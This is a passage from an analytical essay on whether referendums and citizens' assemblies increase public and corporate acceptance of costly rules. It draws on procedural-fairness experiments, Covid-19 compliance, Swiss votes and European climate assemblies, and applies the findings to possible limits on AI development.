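The first Irish experiment weakly suggests the opposite. Germann and colleagues found that neither mini-publics nor referendums helped more among people who considered basic income important. Timothy Earle and Michael Siegrist earlier found in Switzerland and the United States that procedure made no difference when people cared about the issue. The psychologist Linda Skitka argues that procedure matters little to people who hold a strong moral conviction about the outcome.

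A decision about AI could go against people with strong convictions on either side. Someone who believes superintelligence could kill everyone would probably not accept a vote to allow it, however fair, and someone who expects AI to cure a dying relative might not accept a vote for a pause. If the German result holds for AI, a referendum would be most useful after an accident had made many moderate people care about the issue, but if Earle and Siegrist are right, it would be least useful then.

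### How far the two readings disagree

The Swedish researchers concluded that a reasonably democratic government has little to gain from improving how it makes decisions, while the Irish researchers concluded that mini-publics can substantially raise acceptance. But the Swedish study compared the effect of a better procedure with the effect of winning, whereas the Irish study compared one procedure with another among people who had already lost.

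The studies' estimates differ less than their conclusions do. On a scale from 0 to 1, the Irish referendum raised acceptance by about 0.12, a little more than the 0.097 in the first Swedish experiment. If losing lowers acceptance by about 0.4, as it did in the Swedish scenarios, a referendum would make up between a quarter and a third of that loss. A mini-public whose advice the government followed would make up about a seventh if the first Irish experiment is right, and about two-fifths if the second is. These comparisons across countries and issues are rough, but they give a fair idea of the scale. A fair process can probably offset part of the loss in acceptance, but not all of it.

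A government cannot let everyone win, so even a small gain in acceptance could be enough if a limit on AI is barely tolerable to losers. But the Swedish survey on begging found almost no gain from a referendum. Esaiasson and colleagues looked for signs that fairness mattered more to losers than to winners and found none, so the weak result should not be explained by winners, who accept anything, diluting the average. Referendums may instead carry more weight with the Irish than with Swedes, because Ireland had held 19 since 2000 and Sweden has held few. If so, it is unclear how Americans would respond to one on AI, since the United States has never held a national referendum.

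### Answers given within minutes

Scenario experiments are good at isolating the effect of procedure, but they provide little evidence about whether a rule would last. Participants answered questions a few minutes after reading about an invented decision, and many had already forgotten or misunderstood it. In the first Irish experiment, 40% could not correctly recall the final outcome and 27% were wrong about whether parliament or the voters had decided. The results were similar when Germann and colleagues looked only at people who remembered everything, so inattention probably did not create the effects. But if people forget how a decision was made before they finish a questionnaire, it is unlikely to influence their vote three years later.

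Participants also lost nothing. In that experiment 71% of people favoured a basic income, although opinion in Ireland was fairly evenly divided, so most of them were told they would not receive money they had never had. A limit on AI would take something away from people who already had it or were counting on it, and the loss would grow if the technology became more useful. To measure the effect of such a loss, researchers would have to return months later, when participants had felt it and heard a party promise to repeal the rule.

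The questions are imprecise. The Swedish researchers asked, "How willing are you to accept and comply with the decision?" This combines acceptance with compliance, so someone who intends to obey a rule while resenting it has no good answer. It also doesn't measure whether people who accept a decision would still campaign to reverse it.

Acceptance of a rule could also grow over time. People often get used to restrictions they disliked at first, and Esaiasson and colleagues suggest that fair procedures may build trust in government over many years, even if they do little to make people accept a single decision. An experiment with one invented decision cannot detect either effect.

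### What it would mean for a company to accept a limit

The evidence applies most directly to the public. Its implications for AI companies are much less clear, because the people who run, advise and fund a company may not agree on whether a process was fair. The chief executive might admire a citizens' assembly, while the lawyers see grounds to challenge the resulting law and the investors want to recover their money.

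For a company, acceptance could mean obeying the law, not challenging it in court, not lobbying to weaken it, or not moving the restricted work to another country. A company could obey the law and still sue, lobby, and move the work abroad, and Mancur Olson's theory suggests that many would.

The people who run AI companies also differ considerably from the people whom fair procedures seemed to sway. The Irish gains came from citizens who distrusted politicians and presumably liked seeing ordinary people given a say. Executives who can meet a minister already have a say, and an assembly would dilute it. The Australian nursing-home managers who improved after inspections were those who felt inspectors had listened to them, which is a reason to let companies present evidence to an assembly. But a company that made its case and lost would be like the parents in Suburbia, who also made their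 case and mostly judged the council by what it did to their own children's school.

Employees may be easier to influence. An engineer who thinks a limit is fair might refuse to work around it, or might report a colleague who does. Either response would help with compliance, and researchers could test this by giving scenarios to people who work at AI companies. To find out whether the companies themselves had accepted a limit, researchers would have to look at lawsuits, lobbying records and where the companies built their next data centres.

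## Pandemic rules

During the Covid-19 pandemic, governments closed shops and schools, told people to stay at home and fined some of those who went out. People lost wages, schooling and time with dying relatives under these rules, far more than the few cents at stake in a laboratory game. Researchers could observe compliance through phone records of people's movements, as well as ask about it.

The pandemic provides much better evidence about trust than about public participation. Trust in government is a general expectation that officials are honest and competent, and surveys had measured it in many countries before the pandemic. Few governments involved the public in making the rules, and most wrote them within days on the advice of a few scientists. People can trust a government that never consults them, so even a strong link between trust and compliance would not show whether a citizens'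 assembly or a referendum would have helped.

### Trust and staying at home

Bargain and Aminjonov (2020), in *Trust and Compliance to Public Health Policies in Times of COVID-19*, compared 233 regions in 19 European countries between mid-February and early April 2020. They measured trust with a 2016 survey in which people rated politicians from 0 to 10, so the answers could not reflect how governments handled the virus. They used Google's phone-location data to measure how often people went to shops, workplaces and stations.

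Before the lockdowns, movement was about the same in high-trust and low-trust regions. Once the lockdowns began, it fell further in the high-trust regions, except for trips to grocery shops and pharmacies, which the rules mostly allowed. The gap widened as the rules became stricter.

But the effect was small. Where the share of trusting people was one standard deviation (ten percentage points) higher, movement was 1.8% to 2.6% lower, a difference of less than one percentage point of normal movement. Tightening the rules by ten points on a 100-point scale of strictness reduced movement by about five percentage points. Most of the reduction therefore came from the rules, and trust added a little. Bargain and Aminjonov controlled for unemployment, population density and differences between countries, but not for how many people could work from home. If regions with more office jobs also trust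 politicians more, those jobs may explain part of the effect.

Trust in other people seems to have affected COVID-19 infections more than trust in government did. Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues (2022), in *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19*, estimated infections in 177 countries up to September 2021 and adjusted them for factors such as season, altitude and income. Official scores for pandemic preparedness did not predict which countries had fewer infections, and neither did how democratic a country's elections were. Trust in government explained 7.4% of the variation and trust in other people explained 16.5%. If these links are causal, raising every country to Denmark's level of trust in government would have prevented 12.9% of infections, and doing the same for trust in other people would have prevented 40.3%.

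Those effects are large, but there is good reason to doubt that they are fully causal. Bollyky and colleagues tested each factor separately, and countries where people distrust one another also tend to be unequal and corrupt. A poor worker who can't afford to stay at home may distrust his neighbours and catch the virus without the distrust causing the infection. Casey (2023), in *Covid-19*, found that both kinds of trust were similarly linked to fewer deaths across mainly advanced countries, but comparing whole countries has the same weakness.

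The link between trust in government and compliance also has clear exceptions. *The citizen's perception of a shared responsibility during the COVID-19 management* cites a 2021 survey in which 68% of Dutch people but only 20% of Spaniards trusted their governments, and notes that some studies link trust to compliance while others find no link. By autumn 2021, Spain had vaccinated a larger share of its population than the Netherlands. Spaniards may have trusted their doctors more than their ministers. *Trust in Institutions, Not in Political Leaders, Determines Compliance*, which covers several societies, reaches the conclusion in its title.

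### Fairness and duty in Australia and Britain

Surveys of individuals are more relevant to Tom Tyler's theory that people obey authorities they consider legitimate. Murphy, Williamson and colleagues (2020) surveyed 1,595 Australians early in the pandemic for *Why people comply with COVID-19 social distancing restrictions*. Many admitted they had not fully complied. Fear for their own health made people more likely to comply, but a sense of duty to support the authorities mattered more. People who broke the rules may have been less willing to admit to such a duty afterwards.

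Compulsion also strained relations with the authorities. *COVID-19 Conspiracies, Trust in Authorities, and Duty to Comply with Social Distancing* describes another Australian survey, which asked whether the police had issued Covid fines fairly. The average answer was 2.68 on a scale from 1 to 5. When people were asked whether their state government had been heavy-handed, the average was 3.43, with a standard deviation of 1.65. The largest possible standard deviation on this scale is about 2, so many people must have chosen one extreme or the other.

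*How laws affect the perception of norms* used daily surveys from around the start of Britain's lockdown and provides causal evidence that the law changed people's beliefs about social norms, even though the government had not consulted the public. In an emergency, people may therefore learn from an order what others will do. Learning what others will do is also the most likely reason that voting raised cooperation in the laboratory games.

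People lost confidence in the British government when one of its own members seemed to break the lockdown rules. On May 22, 2020, newspapers revealed that Dominic Cummings, the prime minister's chief adviser, had driven from London to Durham during lockdown after his wife fell ill. Daisy Fancourt and colleagues at University College London, who were surveying more than 40,000 people, saw confidence in the government fall in England over the following days, but saw no comparable fall in Scotland or Wales, where separate governments ran the response. This fits Margaret Levi's idea of contingent consent, though the surveys didn't measure whether people then went out more.

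### Voluntary and enforced measures in Germany

A government can also lose support by compelling people to do what they would have done willingly. *Enforcement may crowd out voluntary support for COVID-19 policies* (Schmelz, 2020) surveyed 4,799 Germans in spring 2020 about five measures: a contact-tracing app, vaccination, masks, limits on meeting people and limits on travel. Respondents said how far they would agree to each measure if the government strongly recommended it, and how far if the government made it compulsory and checked compliance.

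Compulsion made no difference to average agreement for masks and travel, and it reduced agreement for the other three measures. Making the app compulsory cut the share who fully agreed to use it from 36% to 18% and raised the share who were completely against it from 22% to 41%. People later downloaded the voluntary app on about 37% of compatible phones, which suggests that the survey answers were related to actual behaviour.

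Economists call this reaction control aversion. People who distrusted the government were more averse to compulsion on all five measures. Older people who had lived under the East German dictatorship were less averse than West Germans of the same age on everything except masks, so resistance to control seems to depend partly on what people are used to. Schmelz still thought enforcement suited masks and travel limits, because other people can see whether someone complies and the effort has to continue for months, during which cheating spreads. She thought it suited the app less, since anyone could leave their phone at home.

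Support for compulsion was also less stable than support for vaccination itself. In *Overcoming COVID-19 vaccination resistance when alternative policies affect the dynamics of conformism*, Schmelz and Bowles (2021) surveyed 2,653 of the same people again in the autumn. The share who fully agreed to be vaccinated under compulsion fell from 44% to 28%, even though daily infections had risen about 15-fold. Willingness to be vaccinated voluntarily hardly changed, so the drop did not simply reflect a loss of faith in vaccines.

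Schmelz and Bowles (2022), in *Opposition to voluntary and mandated COVID-19 vaccination as a dynamic process*, added a third survey. Among the 2,018 people who answered all three, the share opposed to being vaccinated was:

| | Spring 2020 | Autumn 2020 | May 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If voluntary | 20.0% | 18.3% | 12.4% |
| If compulsory | 29.3% | 42.6% | 31.6% |

Only 3.3% of respondents opposed voluntary vaccination in all three surveys, whereas 16.5% opposed compulsory vaccination every time. Three-quarters of this second group had been willing to be vaccinated voluntarily in at least one survey. Schmelz and Bowles therefore thought that an early mandate could have hardened otherwise temporary opposition. They estimated that by late July 2021, when most willing people had been vaccinated, a mandate would have changed few attitudes either way.

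These surveys measured whether people agreed with the rules, not whether they would obey them. Measures that put pressure on the unvaccinated often worked. Melinda Mills and Tobias Rüttenauer studied six countries that began requiring a Covid certificate (proof of vaccination, recovery or a negative test) to enter places such as restaurants. Compared with similar countries, vaccinations rose in France, Italy, Israel and Switzerland around the time the requirement took effect, but not in Germany, where uptake was already about average. A rule can therefore change behaviour, at least for a few weeks, while making people resent it.

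Full vaccine mandates proved harder to keep. In January 2022 Austria's parliament voted 137 to 33 to make vaccination compulsory for adults, with fines of up to €3,600. The government suspended the law in March, before enforcement began, and abolished it that summer. It argued that the Omicron variant was milder, so new facts as well as public resistance contributed to the reversal. In April 2022 the German parliament rejected a mandate for people over 60.

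### Asking the public

Governments rarely asked the public before deciding on pandemic rules. Mouter, Hernandez and Itten organised one of the largest exceptions, in the Netherlands, and described it in *Public participation in crisis policymaking* (2021). Over six days in spring 2020, 26,293 volunteers and a separate panel of 3,358 people, chosen to match the population by age and sex, advised the government on how to relax its lockdown.

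Participants saw eight options online, including reopening "contact professions" such as hairdressing, allowing visits to nursing homes and lifting all restrictions in the northern provinces, which had few infections. For each option they saw estimates of the extra deaths, the jobs and income saved and the added pressure on hospitals. They could combine options as long as pressure on hospitals rose by no more than 50%. This forced them to make the same trade-offs as ministers, although they did not discuss them with each other as members of an assembly would.

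Participants most wanted to reopen the contact professions. They mostly rejected special treatment for the north or for people with immunity, because they thought such exceptions would divide the country. Some wanted to allow family visits because people were already breaking the ban.

About 80% of participants thought this was a good way to involve citizens, but 40% said that taking part made them better able to accept the government's final decision, and only 18% said it would make them more likely to follow the rules. The share roughly halved at each step from approval to acceptance to compliance, much as the effect of fairness shrank in Tyler's surveys. These people had chosen to take part, or at least to complete a long questionnaire, and they were asked about loosening restrictions. The exercise would probably have had less effect on someone who did not take part and faced a new restriction.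 Among participants, 69% thought the experts' advice should count for more than the citizens', and 5% thought the reverse.

On May 6, the day the final results reached the health ministry, the government announced that it would reopen the contact professions. Mouter and colleagues do not know whether they influenced that decision. The consultation might have been more useful as a warning about the certificate that the government began to require in bars and restaurants in September 2021. The certificate gave vaccinated and recovered people an advantage of the kind that participants had disliked. *Preferences for public engagement in decision-making regarding four COVID-19 non-pharmaceutical interventions*, a later Dutch survey, found that people differed widely in how much say they wanted. It suggests that the government may have missed a chance to involve the public in its decisions on the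 certificate and on the night-time curfew of January 2021, which set off several days of riots.

Some governments consulted small panels chosen by lottery. In January 2021 France convened 35 people to advise on its vaccination campaign. That July President Macron announced on television that people would need a health pass for cafés and trains, and more than 200,000 people demonstrated against it on a single Saturday in August. The German state of Baden-Württemberg convened several dozen residents, who met online from December 2020. *Querdenken*, the country's main protest movement against the rules, had begun in the state capital, Stuttgart, in spring 2020. Both panels only advised, and most people probably never heard of them, so they are weak tests of whether such panels can win public consent.

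### The Swiss votes

Switzerland is the best example of binding public participation. Opponents of a new Swiss law can force a popular vote by collecting 50,000 signatures within 100 days, and they did so three times against the Covid-19 Act. The act was already in force each time, so voters were deciding whether to keep it.

| Vote | What voters were deciding | Yes | Turnout |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 13, 2021 | The Act of September 2020, which set out the government's emergency powers and its financial aid | 60.2% | about 60% |
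| November 28, 2021 | Amendments of March 2021, including the legal basis for Covid certificates | 62.0% | 65.7% |
| June 18, 2023 | An extension of some provisions to mid-2024 | 61.9% | 42.5% |

The November vote came closest to testing public support for a costly restriction, because people had needed a certificate to eat inside a restaurant since September. Swissinfo's *Why the Swiss have voted three times on the Covid-19 law* describes an exceptionally bitter campaign, in which opponents of the rules attacked journalists at demonstrations and many people thought the police responded too harshly. Turnout was the fourth-highest in Swiss history. According to the Swiss Federal Statistical Office's *popular votes*, two of the 26 cantons voted against the law.

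The result reflected more than voters' views on certificates, however. The same amendments covered contact tracing, government-supported testing and more money for people whom earlier aid had missed, according to JURIST's *Switzerland voters approve enhanced COVID-19 measures* (2021). A voter who opposed certificates but needed the money had to accept or reject both.

It is hard to say whether the votes made anyone more willing to comply. The certificate had already pushed up vaccinations before the November vote, Omicron reached Switzerland around the same time as the vote, and the government dropped the certificate in February 2022. Any change in vaccinations or protests after November could have come from the virus or the end of the rules. A better test would follow people who voted no and compare them with similar opponents in Austria or southern Germany, who lived under similar rules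 but had no vote.

The results provide some evidence about durability. Support for the law stayed between 60% and 62% for two years, while German support for compulsory vaccination rose and fell by much more. Opponents forced two more votes after losing in June 2021, but by 2023 many seem to have lost interest. About 25% of eligible voters voted no in November 2021, and about 16% did in June 2023. Swissinfo reports that opponents campaigned little before the third vote. Some may have accepted that they had lost, but by then hardly any restrictions were left to oppose. The politician Jean-Luc Addor, who had opposed the law, was still complaining that the government could bring back the "discriminatory" health pass, and he said that "forty percent of the population remains against it".

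### When the danger receded

Elsewhere, willingness to comply began to weaken within months. *Social distancing in America* reports repeated surveys from May to July 2020. Between May and June, people became slightly less likely to feel obliged to obey the pandemic authorities or to see them as fair. Their opinion of the authorities' response then fell more noticeably by July. How obliged they felt to obey the law in general did not change, so the loss was specific to the pandemic authorities. *Motivations and Limits for COVID-19 Policy Compliance in Germany and Switzerland* cites studies that found falling compliance in Norway and Germany in spring 2020.

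People tired most of the rules that were hardest to follow. Anna Petherick and colleagues studied surveys from 14 countries during 2020 and found that people kept less distance from others as the months passed, but wore masks more. Wearing a mask is a small nuisance that becomes a habit, whereas staying away from friends gets harder. If the same is true of AI, the public might get used to a rule such as labelling AI-generated images but grow impatient with a pause that delays a useful product.

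In the United States, opponents of pandemic rules also sought to limit the legal powers used to impose them. Kaiser Health News reported in September 2021 that legislators in all 50 states had proposed limits on public health powers since the pandemic began, and at least 26 states had passed laws that permanently weakened those powers. In Ohio, the Republican legislature gave itself the power to cancel health orders, overriding the veto of a Republican governor, Mike DeWine. Other states barred officials from requiring masks or closing churches. These laws would also limit officials in a future epidemic, even one far deadlier than Covid.

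Voters also took part in this rollback. In May 2021, four weeks before the Swiss first voted to keep their Covid law, Pennsylvanians narrowly approved constitutional amendments that limit a governor's disaster declaration to 21 days unless the legislature extends it. In Michigan, more than 400,000 people signed a petition to repeal the 1945 law that the governor had used for her early lockdown orders. The legislature adopted the petition in July 2021, and the governor could not veto the repeal.

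The outcomes may have differed because the voters faced different choices. The Swiss voted on a law that their parliament had passed, with limits and an expiry date, while Pennsylvanians and Michiganders were deciding whether one person could go on ruling by decree. Party politics may also explain the difference. Attitudes to the pandemic had split sharply between Republicans and Democrats, and in both states a Democratic governor faced a Republican legislature. The Swiss government includes all the main parties, although the largest, the Swiss People's Party, opposed much of the pandemic policy. The comparison is too loose to tell these explanations apart, but neither suggests that a vote makes people favour restrictions.

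### Short emergencies and long ones

Pandemic rules had several advantages that a limit on AI would usually lack. Newspapers reported deaths every day, everybody knew somebody at risk, and people expected the rules to end. Under those conditions, millions of people obeyed rules they had no part in making, at least for a few months. An AI accident with many visible victims might create similar conditions, and a government could then probably order a pause without holding an assembly first.

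If the pause outlasted the public's fear, legislators could end it and also take away the power to order another. An AI regulator might then have less authority than before the accident, just as the American rollback left some health officials with less than they had in 2019.

The Swiss approach might reduce that risk. The Covid-19 Act had expiry dates, and its opponents could force a referendum when parliament extended it. They lost each time, and the last of the contested provisions lapsed on schedule in mid-2024. A government could similarly give an AI pause a two-year limit and let voters decide whether to renew it. But the Swiss had to keep their law for less than four years, and by the third vote it required almost nothing of them. Voters would have to keep renewing a long AI pause while it still burdened them, years after they had last seen the danger, or without ever having seen it.

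## Climate citizens' assemblies

Between 2017 and 2022 Ireland, France, Britain and Luxembourg each asked an assembly chosen by lottery how to cut greenhouse gas emissions. The members heard experts over several weekends and recommended measures that would cost people money. These assemblies are closer to what advocates of an AI assembly have in mind than the little-known pandemic panels are. The Irish and French ones also finished long enough ago that we can see what later governments did with their advice. But all four countries had other reasons to act on climate, so it is hard to tell what they would have done without an assembly.

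### France's promise

In November 2018 protesters in yellow vests blocked roads across France over a planned rise in fuel tax, which the government then cancelled. President Emmanuel Macron later convened the Citizens' Convention for Climate, whose 150 members had to find fair ways to cut emissions by at least 40% from their 1990 level by 2030. According to *La Convention Citoyenne pour le Climat*, by the campaign group Extinction Rebellion UK, Macron promised to submit all their recommendations "unfiltered" to a referendum, a vote in parliament or direct regulation. This sounded like level 2 or 3 on Ovadya and colleagues' scale of participants' power, but in law the Convention stayed at level 1, because nothing obliged Macron to keep his promise.

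The members met seven times between October 2019 and June 2020 and adopted 149 proposals, most of them with more than 90% of the vote, according to The Irish Times. They voted down a 28-hour working week and avoided the carbon tax that had set off the protests. *Deciding Together* (Gougou and Persico, 2020) describes how they also chose a legal route for each proposal. They wanted referendums on changing the constitution and on a new crime of "ecocide", meaning grave harm to the environment, according to Bürgerrat's *Recommendations of the French Climate Assembly* (2020). The public wanted a bigger say, with 81% of just over 1,000 adults polled favouring a referendum on the most important proposals, as Vernaillen reports in *French Citizens want a referendum on climate measures*.

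Within days, Macron refused to lower the motorway speed limit to 110 kilometres an hour, put a 4% levy on large dividends, or reword the constitution's preamble, and he promised to forward the other 146 proposals. DW's *France's citizen climate assembly* (2021) reported that by February 2021 ministers had left more than half of the proposals out of their climate bill. At a last meeting that month, the members rated the government's response at 2.5 out of 10 for its chance of meeting the 2030 target, according to Modern Ghana. Parliament passed the Climate and Resilience Act that July. The government dropped its only planned referendum, on adding the climate to the constitution, after the two chambers failed to agree on the wording.

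Researchers disagree about how many of the proposals survived. The political scientist Dimitri Courant counted about half as rejected, and his essay *The promises and disappointments of the French Citizens’ Convention for Climate* (2021) calls the episode a cautionary tale. Averchenkova, Koehl and Smith (2025) reached a more favorable count in *Policy Impact of the French Citizens’ Convention for the Climate*.

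| | Adopted as proposed | Adopted in a changed form | Not adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Courant, 2021 | 10% | 37% | 53% |
| Averchenkova and colleagues, 2025 | 20% | 51% | 29% |

Some of the gap probably reflects measures the government adopted after 2021, and some reflects how generously each count treats weakened measures. For example, the Convention wanted to end domestic flights wherever a train took less than four hours, but Parliament set the limit at two and a half hours, which ended only three routes. A proposal weakened this way can count as adopted while costing airlines very little.

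A weakened measure can also be strengthened later. The Convention asked for a tax on new cars weighing more than 1,400 kilograms. The government set the threshold at 1,800 in 2022, which spared most models, then lowered it to 1,600 in 2024 and 1,500 in 2026. A count made in 2021 would not have included these later changes.

Averchenkova and colleagues also found that the French government preferred recommendations based on incentives to those based on regulation, and detailed recommendations to vague ones. In 2023, Jonas Lage and colleagues examined 860 recommendations from climate assemblies in ten European countries and the European Union. The assemblies were three to six times as likely as governments' own plans to propose that people consume less, and they usually wanted to achieve this by regulation. An AI pause or licence would also be regulation, which French ministers were more inclined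 to drop.

### The low-emission zones

The Convention also wanted to keep the most polluting vehicles out of city centres. In 2019, Parliament had already required low-emission zones in some cities with bad air, and the 2021 act extended them to every urban area of more than 150,000 people by the end of 2024. Drivers in a zone need a sticker that grades their vehicle from 0, for electric cars, to 5, and each city decides which grades to exclude beyond a national minimum. Both the assembly and Parliament had backed the zones, but the cost fell on people who could not afford a newer car.

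The government began to retreat before most low-emission zones had opened. In 2023 it required cities with acceptable air to exclude only the oldest vehicles, roughly those registered before 1997. In 2025 the novelist Alexandre Jardin led a campaign against the zones on behalf of *les gueux*, the beggars. On May 28, 2025, deputies voted 98 to 51 to abolish the zones, against the government's wishes (The Connexion, *MPs vote to end France's ZFE low-emission zones despite government opposition*). They attached the repeal to a bill on simplifying business rules, and both chambers passed the final version in April 2026 (Denner, *ZFE Abolition*, 2026). Véronique Sarselli, the new president of Lyon's metropolitan authority, welcomed the end of a scheme she considered unfair and unworkable (Métropole de Lyon, *Suppression des ZFE*, 2026).

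France's low-emission zones survived because the Constitutional Council, which reviews French laws, struck out their repeal on May 21, 2026. The Connexion's *Constitutional Council blocks removal of low-emission zones for drivers in France* explains that the council did so on the procedural ground that the repeal had too little to do with the rest of the bill. Marine Le Pen's National Rally then introduced a separate repeal bill. Its preamble, published by the Assemblée nationale, lists five occasions since March 2025 when members of parliament voted against the zones.

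The party brought the bill to the floor on October 8, 2026, a day reserved for its own proposals. According to the parliamentary channel LCP's *ZFE* (2026), deputies voted 164 to 49 against an amendment that would have gutted the bill, but the sitting had to end at midnight, before the final vote. The 164 included deputies from the radical left, who said they wanted zones only where people had alternatives to driving. The National Rally's Pierre Meurin accused opponents of stalling and insisted that there was a majority for repeal.

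The zones were therefore still law after that debate, but their requirements vary by city. Caradisiac's *Cette grande métropole française va interdire les Crit’Air 3 puis 2* (2026) reported that Strasbourg planned to exclude about 43,000 more cars in 2027 while Lyon was holding back. Evidence that the zones work has not secured their future either. *Les ZFE renforcent le verdissement du parc automobile*, published in August 2026 by Insee, the national statistics office, found that nine early zones had encouraged drivers to switch to cleaner cars and helped to cut pollution.

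This counts against the idea that an assembly's support protects a rule. But the test is imperfect, because the zones predated the Convention and most drivers probably never connected the two. A better test would be whether people who did connect them minded the zones any less.

### Ireland's carbon tax

Ireland's Citizens' Assembly, which had 99 members and a chair and is best known for its work on abortion, spent two weekends in autumn 2017 on climate change. The parliamentary resolution that created the assembly required the government to respond to each recommendation but did not commit it to adopting any.

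The members adopted 13 recommendations, each with at least 80% support. Eighty per cent said they would pay higher taxes on high-carbon activities, as long as the state spent the money on the transition and protected the poorest households, and 89% wanted to tax emissions from farming, the country's largest source.

The government left the carbon tax at €20 a tonne in the budget of October 2018, six months after the assembly's report came out. By then parliament had sent the report to a special committee of members from all the main parties. In March 2019 the committee recommended raising the tax to €80 by 2030, although Sinn Féin and the small left-wing parties objected to that recommendation. Green candidates did well in elections that May, and in October the government raised the rate to €26.

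A coalition that included the Greens took office in 2020 and wrote yearly carbon tax increases into that year's Finance Act, with a target of €100 a tonne by 2030, so that finance ministers would not have to decide on each increase. This worked for several years. The government went ahead with the October 2022 increase despite very high energy prices, though it cut another fuel levy to cancel out the effect at the pump. In October 2025 the rate on motor fuels reached €71 a tonne, RTÉ reported, three and a half times its level six years earlier. The same increase was due to apply to heating fuels in May 2026.

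Then fuel prices rose again. In April 2026 the government postponed the May carbon tax increase until October (McNally 2026, *October's carbon tax increases could be paused, hints Simon Harris*). In July the state's climate advisers warned against further delay (The Irish Times 2026, *Heat pump installations must increase twentyfold 'to meet green targets'*). In September Sinn Féin proposed a bill to remove the tax from home heating, and ministers replied that the budget would overtake it (Hosford 2026, *Government says budget will overtake Sinn Féin carbon tax bill*).

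The October budget cut the tax on home heating oil and gas and paused the increases on petrol and diesel. According to The Irish Times' *The Government won't raise carbon tax again* (2026), this will cost the state €177 million a year. The tax raised €1.2 billion in 2025, according to Ní Aodha's *Ireland's carbon tax explained* (2026), so the cost is about 15% of that revenue. The yearly increases that parliament legislated in 2020 no longer stand, but most of the tax remains.

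The increases the government gave up were small. On the schedule in Agriland's *What are the proposed carbon tax increases on fuel until 2030?*, the next one would have added 2.1 cents to a litre of petrol. The economist John FitzGerald complained in The Irish Times' *State must hold firm on carbon tax* (2026) that a small group of protesters had effectively dictated policy. Rural politicians disagreed. Senator Joe O'Reilly, quoted in Anglo Celt's *Cavan Senator welcomes reduction in carbon tax on home-heating oil* (2026), called heating oil "a necessity rather than a choice". The assembly had foreseen this problem and asked for protection for the poorest households. The state did spend part of the revenue on welfare payments, but people notice the price of heating oil more easily than which tax funds their benefits.

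Fianna Fáil and Fine Gael, the two big parties in the 2020 coalition, still led the government that reversed the policy in 2026, but the Greens had lost all but one of their seats in the 2024 election and gone into opposition. This fits Eric Patashnik's argument that reforms need groups with a stake in keeping them. Many people received some of the carbon tax money, but few of them would have organised to defend the tax.

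### Britain and Luxembourg

Six House of Commons committees, rather than the government, commissioned Climate Assembly UK, whose 108 members met in early 2020 to discuss how Britain could reach net zero emissions by 2050. Ministers had not promised to act on its recommendations. The Carnegie Endowment (2020) judged that both this assembly and the French Convention had produced far more ambitious policies than politicians ever had.

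The members strongly supported a tax on flying that rose with how often and how far people flew. No government has introduced such a tax, and in 2021 the Treasury announced a cut in the duty on domestic flights. The members also wanted to end sales of new petrol and diesel cars between 2030 and 2035. Boris Johnson's government set the date at 2030 a few weeks after the assembly's report, Rishi Sunak's moved it to 2035 in 2023, and Labour returned it to 2030 after winning the 2024 election. Each government seems to have chosen the date based on what it thought voters and carmakers would tolerate.

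Sunak justified his delay by warning that going too fast meant "losing the consent of the British people", and in the same speech he ruled out new taxes on flying. Three years earlier, an assembly chosen to resemble the British people had asked for such a tax. Sunak did not have to explain why his position differed from the assembly's, because his government had never asked for its opinion and few voters would have known about it.

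Luxembourg's assembly had a closer link to the government. Prime Minister Xavier Bettel convened its 60 members in 2022 and asked them to go beyond existing climate policy. Parliament debated their 56 recommendations that October, and ministers drew on many of them when they revised the national energy and climate plan the next year. Officials could therefore add the advice to a plan they were already revising, while France had to draft a new law first. Ministers could also adopt a recommendation as a general aim without yet imposing its costs on anyone. The Greens lost their place in government after the 2023 election, so the costlier aims have yet to be tested under ministers who did not choose them.

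### How many people noticed

A citizens' assembly can hardly make the public accept a costly measure if most people have not heard of the assembly. The Irish assembly became famous for its sessions on abortion, and an exit poll at the 2018 abortion referendum found that about two-thirds of voters knew it had taken place. Its climate sessions attracted far less interest, drawing about 1,200 public submissions compared with about 13,000 on abortion.

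The French Convention had the president's backing and months of news coverage, and respondents to the 2020 poll approved of most of its measures, though they disliked the lower speed limit. The poll cannot show that the Convention changed anyone's mind, because people may already have liked insulation grants and cleaner buses. Louis-Gaëtan Giraudet and colleagues, who observed the sessions, concluded in 2022 that the process had created a consensus among members but failed to win significant support from the wider public. This agrees with Cristina Lafont's prediction that the views of a mini-public's members would diverge from those of the people they were chosen to resemble.

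The experiment on Luxembourg's assembly fits this too, since facts about the assembly's membership made little difference to the average resident. Gains were larger in the Irish scenario experiments, but those participants had just read about a mini-public. A real government would have to keep telling busy people about its assembly for years while opponents talked about the cost.

### Promises, parties and costs

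Governments usually act on at least some of what assemblies recommend. A 2020 OECD report had follow-up information on 55 mini-publics. Authorities carried out more than half of the recommendations in 76% of these cases and none in 11%. But the report covered almost 300 processes, and authorities that had ignored the recommendations had less reason to supply information. Many of the processes also dealt with local matters such as town planning, and national assemblies that ask people to pay more or do without something are a harder case.

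| Assembly | Who commissioned it | What they promised | Fate of one costly proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ireland, 2017 | Parliament | A government response to each recommendation | Carbon tax rose until 2025, then stopped rising and fell for heating fuels |
| France, 2019–20 | The president | To pass proposals on "unfiltered" | Low-emission zones became law; parliament voted to repeal them, and a court reinstated them |
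| Britain, 2020 | Six parliamentary committees | Nothing on the government's behalf | No government introduced a frequent-flyer tax |
| Luxembourg, 2022 | The prime minister | To consider the advice in climate policy | Many recommendations entered the national plan |

How much a government promised its assembly did not determine the outcome. Macron promised the most and disappointed his assembly the most. The Irish government promised only a reply, then raised its carbon tax seven years in a row. A sweeping promise may even do harm, because it makes any compromise look like a betrayal.

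The Irish committee probably mattered more. It gave politicians from rival parties eight months to decide which recommendations they could accept, so the new government in 2020 inherited a policy its members had helped write. In France the proposals were tied to Macron, and parties that opposed him had no reason to defend them. But the Irish parties' agreement held only while the tax was bearable. When fuel prices rose, the one large party that had not agreed to the tax led the attack on it.

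The outcomes seem to have depended most on who had to pay. When the cost fell on millions of drivers and householders, governments passed the measure and then retreated once people felt it. When it fell on an organised group, the measure often failed before it became law. In Ireland, 89% of the assembly backed an emissions tax on farmers, more than backed the carbon tax, but farmers have never had to pay it. In France, Macron rejected the dividend levy within days. The French tax on heavy cars did better, perhaps because the buyers are fairly well off, few of them are affected in any one year, and they can avoid the tax by choosing a smaller model.

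A limit on AI would start out like the farm tax or the dividend levy. Its cost would fall on a few companies with access to ministers, so the most likely failure is that the government never legislates. If the limit did pass and later made a popular product more expensive or unavailable, it would also risk a public backlash, and its supporters would need more than the assembly's earlier endorsement to defend it. A high vote in the assembly would be easier to get than the Irish vote for a carbon tax, because the members would be asking someone else to pay.

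## Carbon prices and congestion charges put to voters

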